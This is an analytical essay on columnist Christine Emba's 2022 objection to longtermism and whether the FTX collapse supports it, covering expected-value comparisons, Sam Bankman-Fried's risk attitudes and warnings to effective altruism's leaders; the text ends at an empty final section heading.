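# Christine Emba on effective altruism after the collapse of FTX

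## Effective altruism, longtermism and Emba's objection of September 2022

Christine Emba is an opinion columnist and author in Washington, DC, who wrote about ideas and society for The Washington Post from 2015 to 2024. Her book *Rethinking Sex* (March 2022) argues that consent is necessary in sexual ethics but cannot be the only rule. In September 2022 she used her column to object to what longtermism, a view about the moral weight of the distant future, would mean in practice. Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known donor to effective altruism, the movement in which longtermism developed.

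### The movement and its view of the future

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Democracy Journal's *the long long long run* describes its core idea as a duty to do as much good as possible, not just some. An ordinary donor might support the hospital that treated a parent, or a local food bank. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, a critical survey from October 2022, effective altruists regard such ties as a distraction and compare causes by what each dollar achieves. Their standard example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys cheap, life-saving mosquito nets and distributes them in sub-Saharan Africa and other malarial regions.

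The same reasoning applies to careers. Earning to give means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. In 2012, William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, recommended this path to Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at MIT, as Alice Crary recounts in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). MIT Technology Review reported that Bankman-Fried founded FTX expressly to build a fortune and give 99 percent of it away.

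Longtermism came later, and MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* brought it to a wide public in the summer of 2022. The book defines it as "the idea that positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral priority" (quoted in Capital Research Center's *Some Narrowness in Longtermism*, 2022). This is the moderate form. The strong form holds that the long-run future is *the* key priority. MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Hilary Greaves made the academic argument for the strong form, most fully in their 2021 working paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. *Eigenism* (2026), an ethics paper critical of the view, quotes their 2019 statement that in judging an action, one can often begin by ignoring all its effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers".

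MacAskill's book defends the moderate form of longtermism, though he has called himself sympathetic to the strong one. Rupert Read and Émile Torres, two hostile reviewers, suspect in *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* (2023) that he chose the moderate form for marketing reasons. The difference matters here because Emba's objection is much more damaging to one form than to the other.

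Both forms start from the size of the future. MacAskill writes that even if humanity lasts only a million years, like a typical mammal species, and the population falls to a tenth of today's, 99.5 percent of all human experience still lies ahead. The effects of most present actions will fade long before then, but extinction is permanent. Longtermists therefore give special attention to existential risks, which are threats that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, such as engineered pandemics or uncontrolled AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists name AI as the leading existential threat of this century, and that this ranking affects how much attention goes to speculative future dangers and how much to poverty, global health and climate change.

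### How the argument works in numbers

Effective altruists use expected value to compare buying malaria nets with preventing human extinction. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people has an expected value of five lives, the same as saving five people for certain.

This example uses a hypothetical donor with $10 million, but its figure for the cost of saving a life today rests on real estimates. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, the charity evaluator GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes in the year to January 2026 and expects them to save about 86,000 lives, which works out at just under $5,000 a life. The real cost is somewhat lower, because the 86,000 covers only grants whose primary aim was to reduce deaths, while the $427 million also paid for other things. A commenter on the Effective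 Altruism Forum cited a range of $3,500 to $5,500 for GiveWell's four top charities, in the thread *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?* GiveWell's older calculation for a $7.2 million grant in 2020 gives an idea of what lies behind such figures. GiveWell expected the grant to provide 1.6 million nets and save about 1,700 lives, or one life for about every 940 nets.

If bed nets save one life per $5,000, a donor's $10 million saves 2,000 people now. If the same sum, spent on preventing some catastrophe, cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million, it would save an expected 8,000 of the eight billion people alive today. Including a trillion future people who will exist only if humanity survives would add a million expected lives, bringing the total to about 500 times the number saved by the nets.

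A trillion is a modest figure by longtermist standards. MacAskill's cautious scenario, with 800 million people alive at a time and lives of 80 years, already yields several trillion. The one in a million is another matter. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk $10 million removes, and the comparison depends heavily on it:

| Cut in extinction risk from $10 million | Expected lives among 8 billion people now | Expected lives among a trillion future people | Lives saved by nets |
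|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| One in 10 million | 800 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| One in 100 million | 80 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| One in a billion | 8 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At a one-in-a-million chance, preventing extinction is a better use of money than bed nets even for a donor who cares only about people now alive. The journalist Matthew Yglesias argued along these lines in 2022, saying that to win support for longtermist causes, one need only persuade people that the risks are large and threaten the present generation. That September, Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism, summarised his argument and a contrasting one by the forecaster Eli Lifland, whose rough estimates did not show work on existential risk to be clearly more cost-effective than ordinary global health work. Lifland concluded that the case may depend on counting future people. At one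 in 10 million or one in 100 million it certainly does, because preventing extinction is then better than nets only if a trillion future people count too. At one in a billion, nets are better even if those future people count.

Acting on a small probability is not absurd in itself. Gregory Lewis, whose essay the same newsletter covered, pointed out that society already acts on chances of about one in a million in aviation safety and asteroid defence. The figure of a trillion is easier to challenge, on two grounds.

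One moral objection is that the sum treats a person who never comes into existence as a loss comparable to a death, which plenty of people would deny. MacAskill holds that "increasing the number of good lives makes the world better". Read and Torres reply by imagining a world of 100 people, each with 100 units of happiness, 10,000 in all. Doubling everyone's happiness would bring the total to 20,000. Adding 20,000 people with one unit each, whose lives are barely worth living, would bring it to 30,000. A view that simply maximises the total must prefer the larger population, though most people would not. Yet rejecting the total view does not quite dispose of the longtermist sum. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that anyone who might be mistaken here should give possible people at least some weight, and the numbers are so large that even a small weight is enough.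 At 1 percent of the weight of a living person, the trillion in the first row still contributes 10,000 expected lives, five times as many as the nets save.

The other objection is about the facts. Longtermists tend to say both that existential risk is high and that the future is vast, but David Thorstad has observed that a high risk makes a vast future less likely. If the risk were 10 percent in every century, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average. With today's population and lives of 80 years, that makes roughly 100 billion future people, a tenth of the number in the example, so the expected lives fall from a million to 100,000. Longtermists can keep the larger figure if the risk falls to almost nothing once humanity has survived the next few centuries. Most prominent writers on existential risk believe it will, though this is a bold forecast.

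### Emba's objection

Emba's column appeared during a burst of press attention to longtermism. *What We Owe the Future* had reached the New York Times bestseller list in its first week, and Future Matters was writing of a "deluge of media." Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, who direct a project on AI and equality at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, were among those who took up her criticism. They quoted her in the Council's article *Long-termism* (29 September 2022), and this account of her argument relies on their quotations and paraphrase.

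Emba began by conceding that longtermism is "compelling at first blush" and, according to Kaspersen and Wallach, that it can seem impossible to disagree with. But she objected that "as a value system, its practical implications are worrisome". Kaspersen and Wallach single out the implication that longtermism means seeing "preventing existential threats to humanity as the most valuable philanthropic cause".

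So the objection is to what follows from the premises, not to the premises themselves. One can find each step reasonable and still be alarmed by the conclusion. In the example, a donor who accepts the trillion future people has no room left for judgement about malaria. Nets rank lower whether the cut in risk is one in a million or one in 100 million, and would do so until it fell below one in 500 million. Even a much worse malaria season or nets at half the price would hardly change the ranking.

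Longtermists would agree that their view has large implications. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, write that it has "major revisionary practical implications if correct", among them a major reallocation of resources and collective attention. Emba and the longtermists disagree about what to make of this. Her worry could mean that a conclusion so far from ordinary moral judgement is evidence of a mistake in the premises. It could also mean that people who act on the conclusion will do harm, by neglecting those in need now, even if the premises are true. The sentences that Kaspersen and Wallach quote fit both readings. The two readings call for different replies, because a philosopher can defend the premises with an argument, but whether harm follows depends on what believers do with their money.

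The objection also fits strong longtermism better than moderate longtermism. Moderate longtermists treat the long-run future as one key priority among several, which does not imply that preventing existential threats is the *most* valuable cause, so they can keep paying for malaria nets. Still, Emba's description of where the movement was heading was fair. MIT Technology Review reported a few weeks later that a growing number of effective altruists now put causes such as AI safety and the prevention of engineered pandemics ahead of nets and vitamin A. Bankman-Fried had set up the FTX Future Fund that year to make grants for humanity's long-term prospects, and by June it had made 262 grants and investments. However, nets had not lost their funding. GiveWell directed more than $187 million to malaria nets and medication in 2021 alone, while Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook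 co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had put $260 million into the risks of advanced AI since its founding.

### What Kaspersen and Wallach added

In the rest of the Carnegie Council article, Kaspersen and Wallach go well beyond the lines they take from Emba. They accept that societies can think too little about the future. Most people, they say, now agree that it would have been worth sacrificing living standards earlier to move away from fossil fuels. But they find it hard to say how much to give up. They imagine a plan to devote a quarter of all human resources to stopping asteroids, with universities working mainly on tracking technology and factories making missile parts. That would be absurd and spending nothing would be foolish, but the right share between the two is not obvious. A longtermist would use expected value to find it. The table above illustrates a problem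 with this method, which is that changing one unmeasured number by a factor of ten or a hundred can reverse the result.

In some of Kaspersen and Wallach's cases, the precaution is itself dangerous. Researchers can create lethal pathogens to develop treatments for a future pandemic, and a pathogen can escape from the laboratory before the treatment exists. People who give great weight to future generations may accept that risk, while those who care first about the safety of people alive today may want strict limits on the research. Funding creates a simpler conflict, because a dollar spent preparing for a hypothetical pandemic cannot also treat an existing disease. Kaspersen and Wallach therefore ask who should make the sacrifice and who should decide. Emba's objection, as they quote it, concerns which cause comes first, so it would apply even to a perfectly democratic government that ranked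 causes as longtermists do. Their own objection would also apply to a small group of donors who ranked causes correctly, because it concerns who decides.

On this point they had support from inside the field. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and by some definitions a longtermist himself, told MIT Technology Review that a few key funders with a particular ideology select, knowingly or not, for ideas that resonate with it, and that researchers who want money learn to frame their work in its terms.

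Kaspersen and Wallach's most serious accusation is that the argument, though well meant, serves vested interests, which is why their subtitle refers to a Trojan horse. They ask the reader to picture a billionaire whose technology does harm now and might wipe out humanity later. Regulating the present harms would cut into profits, so the billionaire pays to raise the profile of thinkers who talk about extinction instead. They say that this strategy is "particularly evident" in debates about AI, and that institutes studying the existential risks of AI get much of their funding from the same billionaires who are racing to build it, while researchers studying harmful applications already in use struggle to get funding.

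The claim about funding is plausible. MIT Technology Review's list of donors to longtermist causes includes Moskovitz, Elon Musk, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The claim about motive needs more evidence than a list of rich men, and Kaspersen and Wallach offer only the imagined billionaire. Even a proven motive would not weaken the argument for longtermism, because a self-interested donor can fund a sound idea. It would be a good reason to check the idea more carefully and to ask which other ideas never found a donor.

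They also object to the underlying theory, longtermism, which they call a form of utilitarianism, or more broadly of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. In their view, its promoters use attractive slogans to get around centuries of criticism of such theories. This description is too narrow, because the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, one of longtermism's main defenders, also bases duties to future people on the debt that the present generation owes earlier ones for their sacrifices.

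*Our Common Agenda*, the manifesto of United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres, had prompted the article. The manifesto declared that it was time to "think for the long term" and proposed a "Futures Laboratory" to help governments do so. Kaspersen and Wallach feared what such harmless-sounding words might later be used to justify, though they did not accuse Guterres of serving billionaires. They wanted to know which other social goods and human rights would lose money and attention as a result.

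## What Emba and The Washington Post published after FTX collapsed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried had let Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned, spend money belonging to the exchange's customers, and when they asked for it back, FTX did not have enough. The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* puts his fortune at $26.5 billion at its peak. Almost nothing was left of it by 14 November, when *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022) reported on the damage to philanthropy.

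MacAskill, who had steered Bankman-Fried towards earning to give ten years earlier, had since helped him give the money away. The FTX Foundation's website listed MacAskill on a team of five, all with ties to Oxford, according to The NonProfit Times. When the exchange failed, MacAskill and the FTX Future Fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, resigned from the fund. Fortune (2022) quoted a tweet in which MacAskill wrote of his rage at Bankman-Fried and his "sadness and self-hatred for falling for this deception". He discussed the relationship again in an April 2024 interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), which also covered whether the movement had deliberately made Bankman-Fried its spokesman.

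FTX's pledges to effective altruism were smaller than the publicity suggested. The New Republic put them at $160 million, about 0.6 percent of Bankman-Fried's peak fortune. The NonProfit Times compared him unfavourably with the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, who had just announced gifts of $1.99 billion to 343 organisations in seven months. Still, the money mattered to the people expecting it, and The Washington Post reported that most of the pandemic-prevention work Bankman-Fried had paid for stopped suddenly. Our World in Data, a research site, escaped the trouble. It had applied to the Future Fund and received an offer, but its trustees turned the money down after due diligence and other checks, its founder Max Roser told Fortune.

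A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and money laundering in early November 2023. The New Statesman then reissued McBain's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* (2023), an essay from that September, under a line about whether the philosophy would survive. In March 2024 the judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison, and in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024) Wenar called for a trial of the philosophy as well. Bankman-Fried appealed but was still in prison in early 2026. In *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves*, a book review for the legal site Lawfare, Beck describes him as roughly two years into the sentence and quotes a 12 February message, from an X account in his name, praising President Trump's treatment of crypto companies.

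### Emba's own work after November 2022

Emba had published a warning about the Future Fund's guiding idea only two months before the fund lost its money, so she had an obvious occasion to return to it. No signed piece in which she did so has been found in the Post, The Atlantic or The New York Times, nor has any interview in which she discusses effective altruism, longtermism, Bankman-Fried or the risks of AI. Such a piece may still exist. The record of her later work consists largely of biographies, podcast notes, an award entry and a hiring announcement, which mention only a columnist's best-known articles. A short column about FTX from the winter of 2022 could easily be missing from them.

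Emba's big success at the Post, where she stayed until 2024, was an essay about men, "Men are lost. Here's a map out of the wilderness," published in July 2023. While researching *Rethinking Sex*, she had noticed that many men were struggling in education, work and relationships, and the essay grew out of that observation, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Mind the Gap* (2026). The essay brought in thousands of responses from readers and hundreds of new subscriptions, and was the opinion section's top story of the year by engagement, according to the Online Journalism Awards entry *Christine Emba on masculinity*.

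Her interviews for the rest of that summer also focused on the essay's subject. She appeared on The Back Room with Andy Ostroy on 12 August, in the episode *Christine Emba* (2023). A month later, on The Unspeakeasy With Meghan Daum (2023), she discussed dating, Jordan Peterson and Andrew Tate as models of masculinity, and how her own thinking had changed since college. On 19 September, she and Richard Reeves, president of the American Institute for Boys and Men, discussed what a healthy masculinity might look like on Breaking Ground (2023). The notes to the three episodes do not mention Bankman-Fried, although his trial was about to start and was widely covered in the press.

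The Atlantic hired Emba as a staff writer in 2024. In a note to staff that Editor & Publisher reprinted, its editor in chief, Jeffrey Goldberg, said she had written memorably about "relationships, masculinity, sex, race, wealth, and much more". Goldberg named no article on philanthropy, though the subject might fall under wealth. He also said she had covered technology and innovation as a deputy editor at the Economist Intelligence Unit, so a column on the risks of AI would have been consistent with her earlier work.

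Emba has since moved to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. According to Cardus, a Canadian think tank, her subjects there are gender and sexuality, feminism, masculinity, youth culture and social norms, and she is also a contributing writer at The New York Times. Spokane Public Radio interviewed her in April 2026 about the growing divide between men and women. Her Times essay of 8 October 2026, "The Cornell Case Exposes What We Can't Say", was about sexual consent.

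Emba seems to have taken up longtermism only once, and her main interests lay elsewhere before and after. That would explain her silence about FTX even if she never changed her mind. It would be just as wrong to read the silence as satisfaction at having been right, since the surviving quotations from her 2022 column are about which causes deserve money and don't predict fraud.

### The Post's coverage and its editorial of October 2023

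Her newspaper, by contrast, returned to the subject several times. Six days after the bankruptcy, its news pages carried Tiku's *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny* (2022), which traced his connection with effective altruism back to his meeting with MacAskill at MIT. Tiku described a movement that had spent more than a decade recruiting students from elite universities and encouraging them to take high-paying jobs in finance. The libertarian magazine Reason accused the paper of handling Bankman-Fried gingerly, citing its report on his pandemic-prevention spending. That report may have been gentle, but Tiku's headline alone makes the charge hard to apply to the whole paper. In the opinion section, Michael Lewis's *Sam Bankman-Fried, a personal verdict* (2024) looked back on the affair. Lewis, who had followed Bankman-Fried since before the collapse, wrote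 that he had begun with no angle and certainly no "theory of the case".

The article closest to Emba's subject was an October 2023 editorial, published during the trial, in which the Post's editorial board considered what Bankman-Fried's philanthropy meant for effective altruism. The board called him "allegedly fraudulent" because the jury had not yet reached a verdict, and wrote that the high visibility of one such operator "does not discredit the entire effective-altruism movement". The board said most members had been furious when they learned what FTX had done, had quickly repudiated Bankman-Fried, and had "engaged in serious reflection about the flaws in their thinking" that might have contributed.

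The board was much harsher about longtermism, which it discussed last, when considering where philanthropists should direct their attention. *Modest Credit Where Credit Is Due File* (2023), a blog post of 17 October, reproduces the passage. The board explained that Bankman-Fried had supported the longtermists within effective altruism, who think it more important to counter existential risks such as superintelligent AI, pathogens or nuclear catastrophe than near-term ones such as global poverty or climate change. They calculate that preventing the loss of millions of future lives is worth more than saving one life today, so they want to reorient giving radically. The board objected that they identify these threats "with an undue sense of certainty" and put them ahead of helping people now alive. It called this "an arid conception of giving that flatters the fascinations of its adherents"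 and said it excuses them from facing present suffering.

The board used Bankman-Fried to introduce longtermism, but its criticism does not depend on his guilt and could have stood unchanged if FTX had been honest and solvent. The board therefore clears effective altruism of guilt by association but condemns one part of it, longtermism, on separate grounds.

Those grounds are not equally strong. Almost anyone would rather prevent millions of deaths than one if both results were certain, so the board's comparison misses the actual dispute. Longtermists ask people to prefer a very small chance of preventing extinction, mostly for the sake of people who may never exist. The complaint about certainty is a good objection to relying on that chance, since its size is a guess. But it doesn't address whether possible people count, which is a moral question that better estimates wouldn't settle. It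 is also odd to list climate change beside poverty as a near-term risk, when much of the harm from today's emissions will fall on people not yet born.

The board turned from the theory to its adherents when it used the words "flatters" and "excusing". Kaspersen and Wallach had suspected billionaires of promoting longtermism to protect their profits. The board suspected ordinary adherents of liking it because it makes their intellectual hobbies look important and spares them from looking at misery. That may be true of some of them, but the passage contains no evidence for it, and here too a bad motive would not make the theory false.

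The blogger who reproduced the passage thought the editorial "somewhat good" but too kind. The board had linked approvingly to posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, but the blogger thought the people posting there had not changed their priorities at all and were merely angry that their rich patron was a con man. The board and the blogger disagree less than they seem to, since someone who concludes from the FTX affair that the movement should vet its donors has reflected seriously and may still think pandemics are the most urgent problem in the world.

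The blogger also argues that anyone who refuses to discount the future ends up comparing infinities. A billion people alive in every year for ever would live an infinite number of years in total, and so would ten people. If the two totals are equal, a longtermist has no reason to prefer the larger population, and the instruction to maximise future welfare is gibberish.

The difficulty is real for an endless future, but the longtermist case does not need one. MacAskill's million years is finite, and over that period a billion people plainly have more life in total than ten. A steady risk of extinction also keeps the expected total finite, even without a fixed end date. Discounting would work too. At 1 percent a year, an endless stream of one life-year per year is worth only about 100 life-years today, so the billion people would be worth 100 billion life-years and the ten people 1,000. Longtermists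 mostly reject that kind of discounting because it treats a person's welfare as less important merely for coming later. But they can accept the allowance for extinction risk, which is enough to answer the blogger.

### Whether Emba sat on the editorial board

Several biographies call Emba a member of the Post's editorial board, so she may have had a hand in the editorial. The Washington Post does not sign its editorials, which it describes as the views of the paper as an institution, "as determined through debate among members of the editorial board". In October 2020, three years before the editorial on Bankman-Fried, the page with that description listed Emba separately from the members, in a group of mostly editors who "also take part in board discussions".

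Emba was probably still not on the Post's editorial board in February 2023. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that month that Jonathan Capehart's resignation had left the board all white, and Emba is Black. Axios did not mention her, so this is an inference that depends on the report being accurate. A Post spokesperson responded by naming other writers who regularly contributed editorials, Keith Richburg and Mili Mitra, but not Emba.

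Emba was on The Washington Post's editorial board by 2024. The Atlantic's announcement describes her as "most recently" a columnist and a member of the board, and Big Think's *Christine Emba*, an undated biography, agrees. Neither gives a starting date. If Axios was right, she joined between February 2023 and her departure the following year, a period that includes October 2023.

Evidence from that autumn weakly suggests that Emba joined the board later. Podcast notes from August and September 2023 describe her as a columnist, or a columnist and editor, and do not mention the board. But hosts often reuse old biographies, and many would introduce a board member simply as a columnist. The Post did announce one new member at the time, the essayist Shadi Hamid, who was to join on 1 October, according to Ahmed's *WaPo adds two to its Opinion section* (2023). No similar notice for Emba has turned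 up, but Hamid was a new hire, and the paper may have seen no need to announce the appointment of someone who had worked there since 2015. Charles Lane and Stephen Stromberg jointly took over leadership of the board from Karen Tumulty in mid-September, according to Ahmed's *Lane, Stromberg take on new roles at WaPo Opinion* (2023). They might have brought in new members, but that is a guess. It remains unclear whether Emba was on the board in October 2023.

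Even a firm date would not establish whether Emba wrote the editorial or agreed with it. Richburg and Mitra were apparently writing editorials without belonging to the board, so a person outside it could have drafted this one. Board members could also disagree with an editorial. Capehart was a member in December 2022, when the board published an editorial on the Senate runoff in Georgia, and he disagreed with it strongly enough to resign. Emba could have been on the board in October 2023 and argued against the passage on longtermism, or missed the discussion. Both the passage and her column express concern that people alive today will lose out to future generations, but this was a common complaint by then. Kaspersen and Wallach had raised it within weeks of her column, and any editorial writer who had followed the debate would have known it.

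## Whether the FTX scandal supports Emba's objection

After FTX collapsed, critics of effective altruism made three complaints, often together. Emba had already made one of them, that longtermists are wrong to put existential risk above helping people in need now. Other writers argued that people who try to maximise expected good will talk themselves into fraud or reckless bets. Still others argued that the movement had come to depend on a few rich donors and so ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried.

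Any of these could be true without the others. If Bankman-Fried had stolen the same money and spent all of it on mosquito nets, his customers would have lost just as much, but Emba would not have objected to his priorities. Her objection would have applied in full, without any scandal, if he had run an honest exchange and given his whole fortune to preventing pandemics.

The complaints also call for different evidence. Judging the ranking of causes requires estimates of how much risk a donation removes and a moral argument about future people. Judging whether maximising leads to fraud would require evidence of what the people at FTX were thinking when they took the money, or of whether maximisers commit fraud more often than comparable people. Judging the movement's leaders requires knowing what they heard, when, and what they did. The collapse revealed a good deal about what the leaders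 had heard and something about how Bankman-Fried reasoned, but almost nothing about whether pandemics deserve more money than malaria.

### The repeated bet

Ten months before the bankruptcy, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, an episode of his podcast Conversations with Tyler. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges actions only by the total happiness they produce. He also felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means valuing a gamble at its expected value.

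Cowen then proposed a game with a 51 percent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

| Rounds played | Earths if every round is won | Chance that anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 2 | 4 | 26% | 1.04 |
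| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00014% | 1.49 |

Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, even though playing forever makes losing everything certain. The chance of surviving ten rounds is about 1 in 840. Cowen asked whether repeated play would not "St. Petersburg paradox" Bankman-Fried into nonexistence, referring to an old puzzle about a coin game that has infinite expected winnings but that nobody would pay much to enter. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

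He did offer caveats, asking how anyone could know that the odds were real and assuming that the two Earths could not interact, since otherwise people might have settled the second one anyway. Cowen told him to hold all that constant, and he agreed to "take the pure hypothetical". He never quite said that he would play, but Cowen took him to have accepted and he did not object. The caveat about the second Earth was a good one, because even a risk-neutral player should refuse if the second Earth were worth less than about 96 percent as much as the first.

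The game tests attitudes to risk, and the weight given to future people makes no difference to it. One round raises the expected number of lives by 2 percent, whether eight billion or a trillion are at stake. A donor who cared only about malaria could face the same choice. If they staked $10 million, enough to save 2,000 people with bed nets, on ten such rounds in a row, the expected number of lives saved would rise to about 2,440, but there would be an 839 in 840 chance that nobody would get a net.

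FTX is still relevant to longtermism, because longtermists also rank causes by expected value. Anyone who concludes from FTX that risk neutrality is a mistake therefore has some reason to doubt the strong longtermist's calculation. But while cautious donors who hate the thought of achieving nothing will buy bed nets, those who most want to avoid a terrible outcome for the world will pay extra to reduce the risk of extinction. This second group would also be especially unlikely to accept Cowen's game.

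Bankman-Fried made a similar case for risk-taking in April 2022 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in the movement. 80,000 Hours presented him as a model of an ambitious, high-impact career, but withdrew the endorsement in a note added to the interview six days after the bankruptcy. After the collapse, Sarah Constantin tried to work out which step in his reasoning was wrong in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, without giving up calculated risks or probabilities altogether. She also reports Vipul Naik's broader view that the whole movement pushes young people too hard towards risks such as starting companies.

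An appetite for risk helps explain how Alameda could lose so much, but it does not explain the deception. A risk-neutral trader can bet his own money honestly, and FTX's customers had not agreed to any bet.

### MacAskill's reply and its critics

Within days of the bankruptcy, MacAskill answered the charge that effective altruism excuses such deception. In tweets that the Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* reproduces, he wrote that the community had for years stressed integrity, honesty and "the respect of common-sense moral constraints", and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had not listened.

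MacAskill gave his reasons more fully in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that even a pure utilitarian should take common-sense moral rules seriously and be extremely sceptical of any reasoning that departs wildly from them, because there are strong practical reasons to act with integrity. He adds that utilitarianism is only one of many plausible moral views, so someone unsure which is right should also respect the prohibitions of the others.

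The claim about what the movement had taught is mostly fair. *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, warns against "doing bad things while believing they were doing good". In a 2017 article on harmful careers, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd also generally advise against doing harm for a greater good, but allow exceptions in extraordinary circumstances. MacAskill concedes that he used to emphasise what was distinctive about effective altruism and treated the warning against naive utilitarianism as an afterthought.

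It is less clear whether such limits would restrain a determined longtermist. MacAskill says over a million people lost money in the collapse. A longtermist can credit a single $10 million project with a million expected lives, as in the comparison with bed nets, or roughly one for every person who lost money. If only consequences matter, the case against stealing to fund the project depends on the chance of discovery and the damage that would follow, and an overconfident person will underestimate that chance. So MacAskill's appeal to moral uncertainty is the more important of his two arguments, because it can rule out theft before anyone calculates the consequences. It also means that a very large future makes firm moral limits more necessary, which links longtermism to the worry about fraud. Emba does not make this link in the lines that the Carnegie Council article quotes.

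Ryan Carey, replying to another commenter under MacAskill's post, argued that the movement had contributed to the fraud by supplying most of FTX's leadership, some of its early money, a good reputation for its founder and, most importantly, an ideology. Carey describes Bankman-Fried's professed outlook as an extreme variant of effective altruism and says that Bankman-Fried had argued a decade earlier, on a web forum called Felicifia, that stealing was not wrong in principle. This is evidence that Bankman-Fried lacked a principle that might have stopped him, but it doesn't show why he took the money.

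Carey also argues from statistics that effective altruists are about a millionth of the world's population yet have committed more than 10 percent of the largest financial frauds in history. But on a list of the ten or so largest frauds, 10 percent is a single case, and any group picked out because one of its members committed an enormous fraud will be overrepresented. A comparison with other founders of cryptocurrency firms would be more informative. He mentions three other instances of crypto crime around the movement, which are better evidence but still few.

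MacAskill prefers a more ordinary explanation. Effective altruists are probably about as likely to commit crimes as other people of similar backgrounds, fraud is surprisingly common, and FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. This better explains why nobody stopped the fraud than why four people took part in it. MacAskill notes that everyone he had heard from described one of the four, Nishad Singh, as kind, thoughtful and honest, and concludes that good character is no safeguard. But kind and thoughtful people might also join a fraud because they believe the money will do great good, so Singh's case fits Carey's explanation at least as well.

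### What the movement's leaders had heard

The main evidence on the movement's dependence on rich donors comes from TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, an investigation based on interviews and internal documents. In April 2018, four executives at Alameda offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results, and wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and the four left, as did about half of the firm's 30 employees.

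One of them was Tara Mac Aulay, who had co-founded Alameda after running the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to four people with knowledge of the conversations, she and others warned MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, a head of Open Philanthropy. TIME's sources said the leaders played down the concerns or treated them as a typical startup quarrel. Bankman-Fried left the Centre's board in 2019. In 2022 his Future Fund, which Beckstead ran, gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill. When Elon Musk, who was then buying Twitter, asked MacAskill that year whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

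None of the people who raised concerns told TIME that they had warned of a specific crime or foreseen the fraud. A former Alameda employee writes in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that those who quit before FTX existed could not have known first-hand about its improper relationship with Alameda.

MacAskill says he heard that Bankman-Fried was reckless, managed people badly and wanted to double down rather than accept a lower return. But the people who left Alameda had also expected it to fail. When Alameda and FTX made billions instead, he concluded that either they had been wrong or Bankman-Fried had matured. The main investor in the dispute had kept some money in the firm, and by 2022 some of the former critics were trading on FTX or taking grants from the Future Fund.

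Commenters on the post found two weaknesses in this account. One noticed that every concern MacAskill lists is about competence, while TIME's sources say they stressed dishonesty. Another said that the former critics' later behaviour proves nothing, because staying close to FTX gave them access to its money.

It would be unreasonable to expect philosophers to detect a fraud that professional investors missed. In March 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on customer funds within the year at 1.3 percent. One commenter on MacAskill's post had estimated the risk at 10 percent a year in November 2021, but expected hacks or bad investments and had lowered the estimate to 5 percent by March. But declining to vouch for someone requires much less evidence than predicting a fraud, and the leaders had heard enough to decline. The trustees of Our World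 in Data had turned down the Future Fund's money without knowing about any crime.

The amount of money must have made it harder to refuse. 80,000 Hours had introduced Bankman-Fried to its listeners as the biggest source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. It is still unknown how much the money influenced the leaders. Effective Ventures, the Centre's parent organisation, commissioned an investigation from the law firm Mintz. A departing board member wrote in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* that the investigation dealt mainly with the organisation's legal exposure and that most of the results stayed private.

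MacAskill now advises members to be stricter than their neighbours, like a driver who keeps to 30 miles an hour in a 30 zone where everyone else does 35. A commenter replied that Bankman-Fried had been doing 60, and that the people who saw it needed the courage to stop him.

### The case from people alive today

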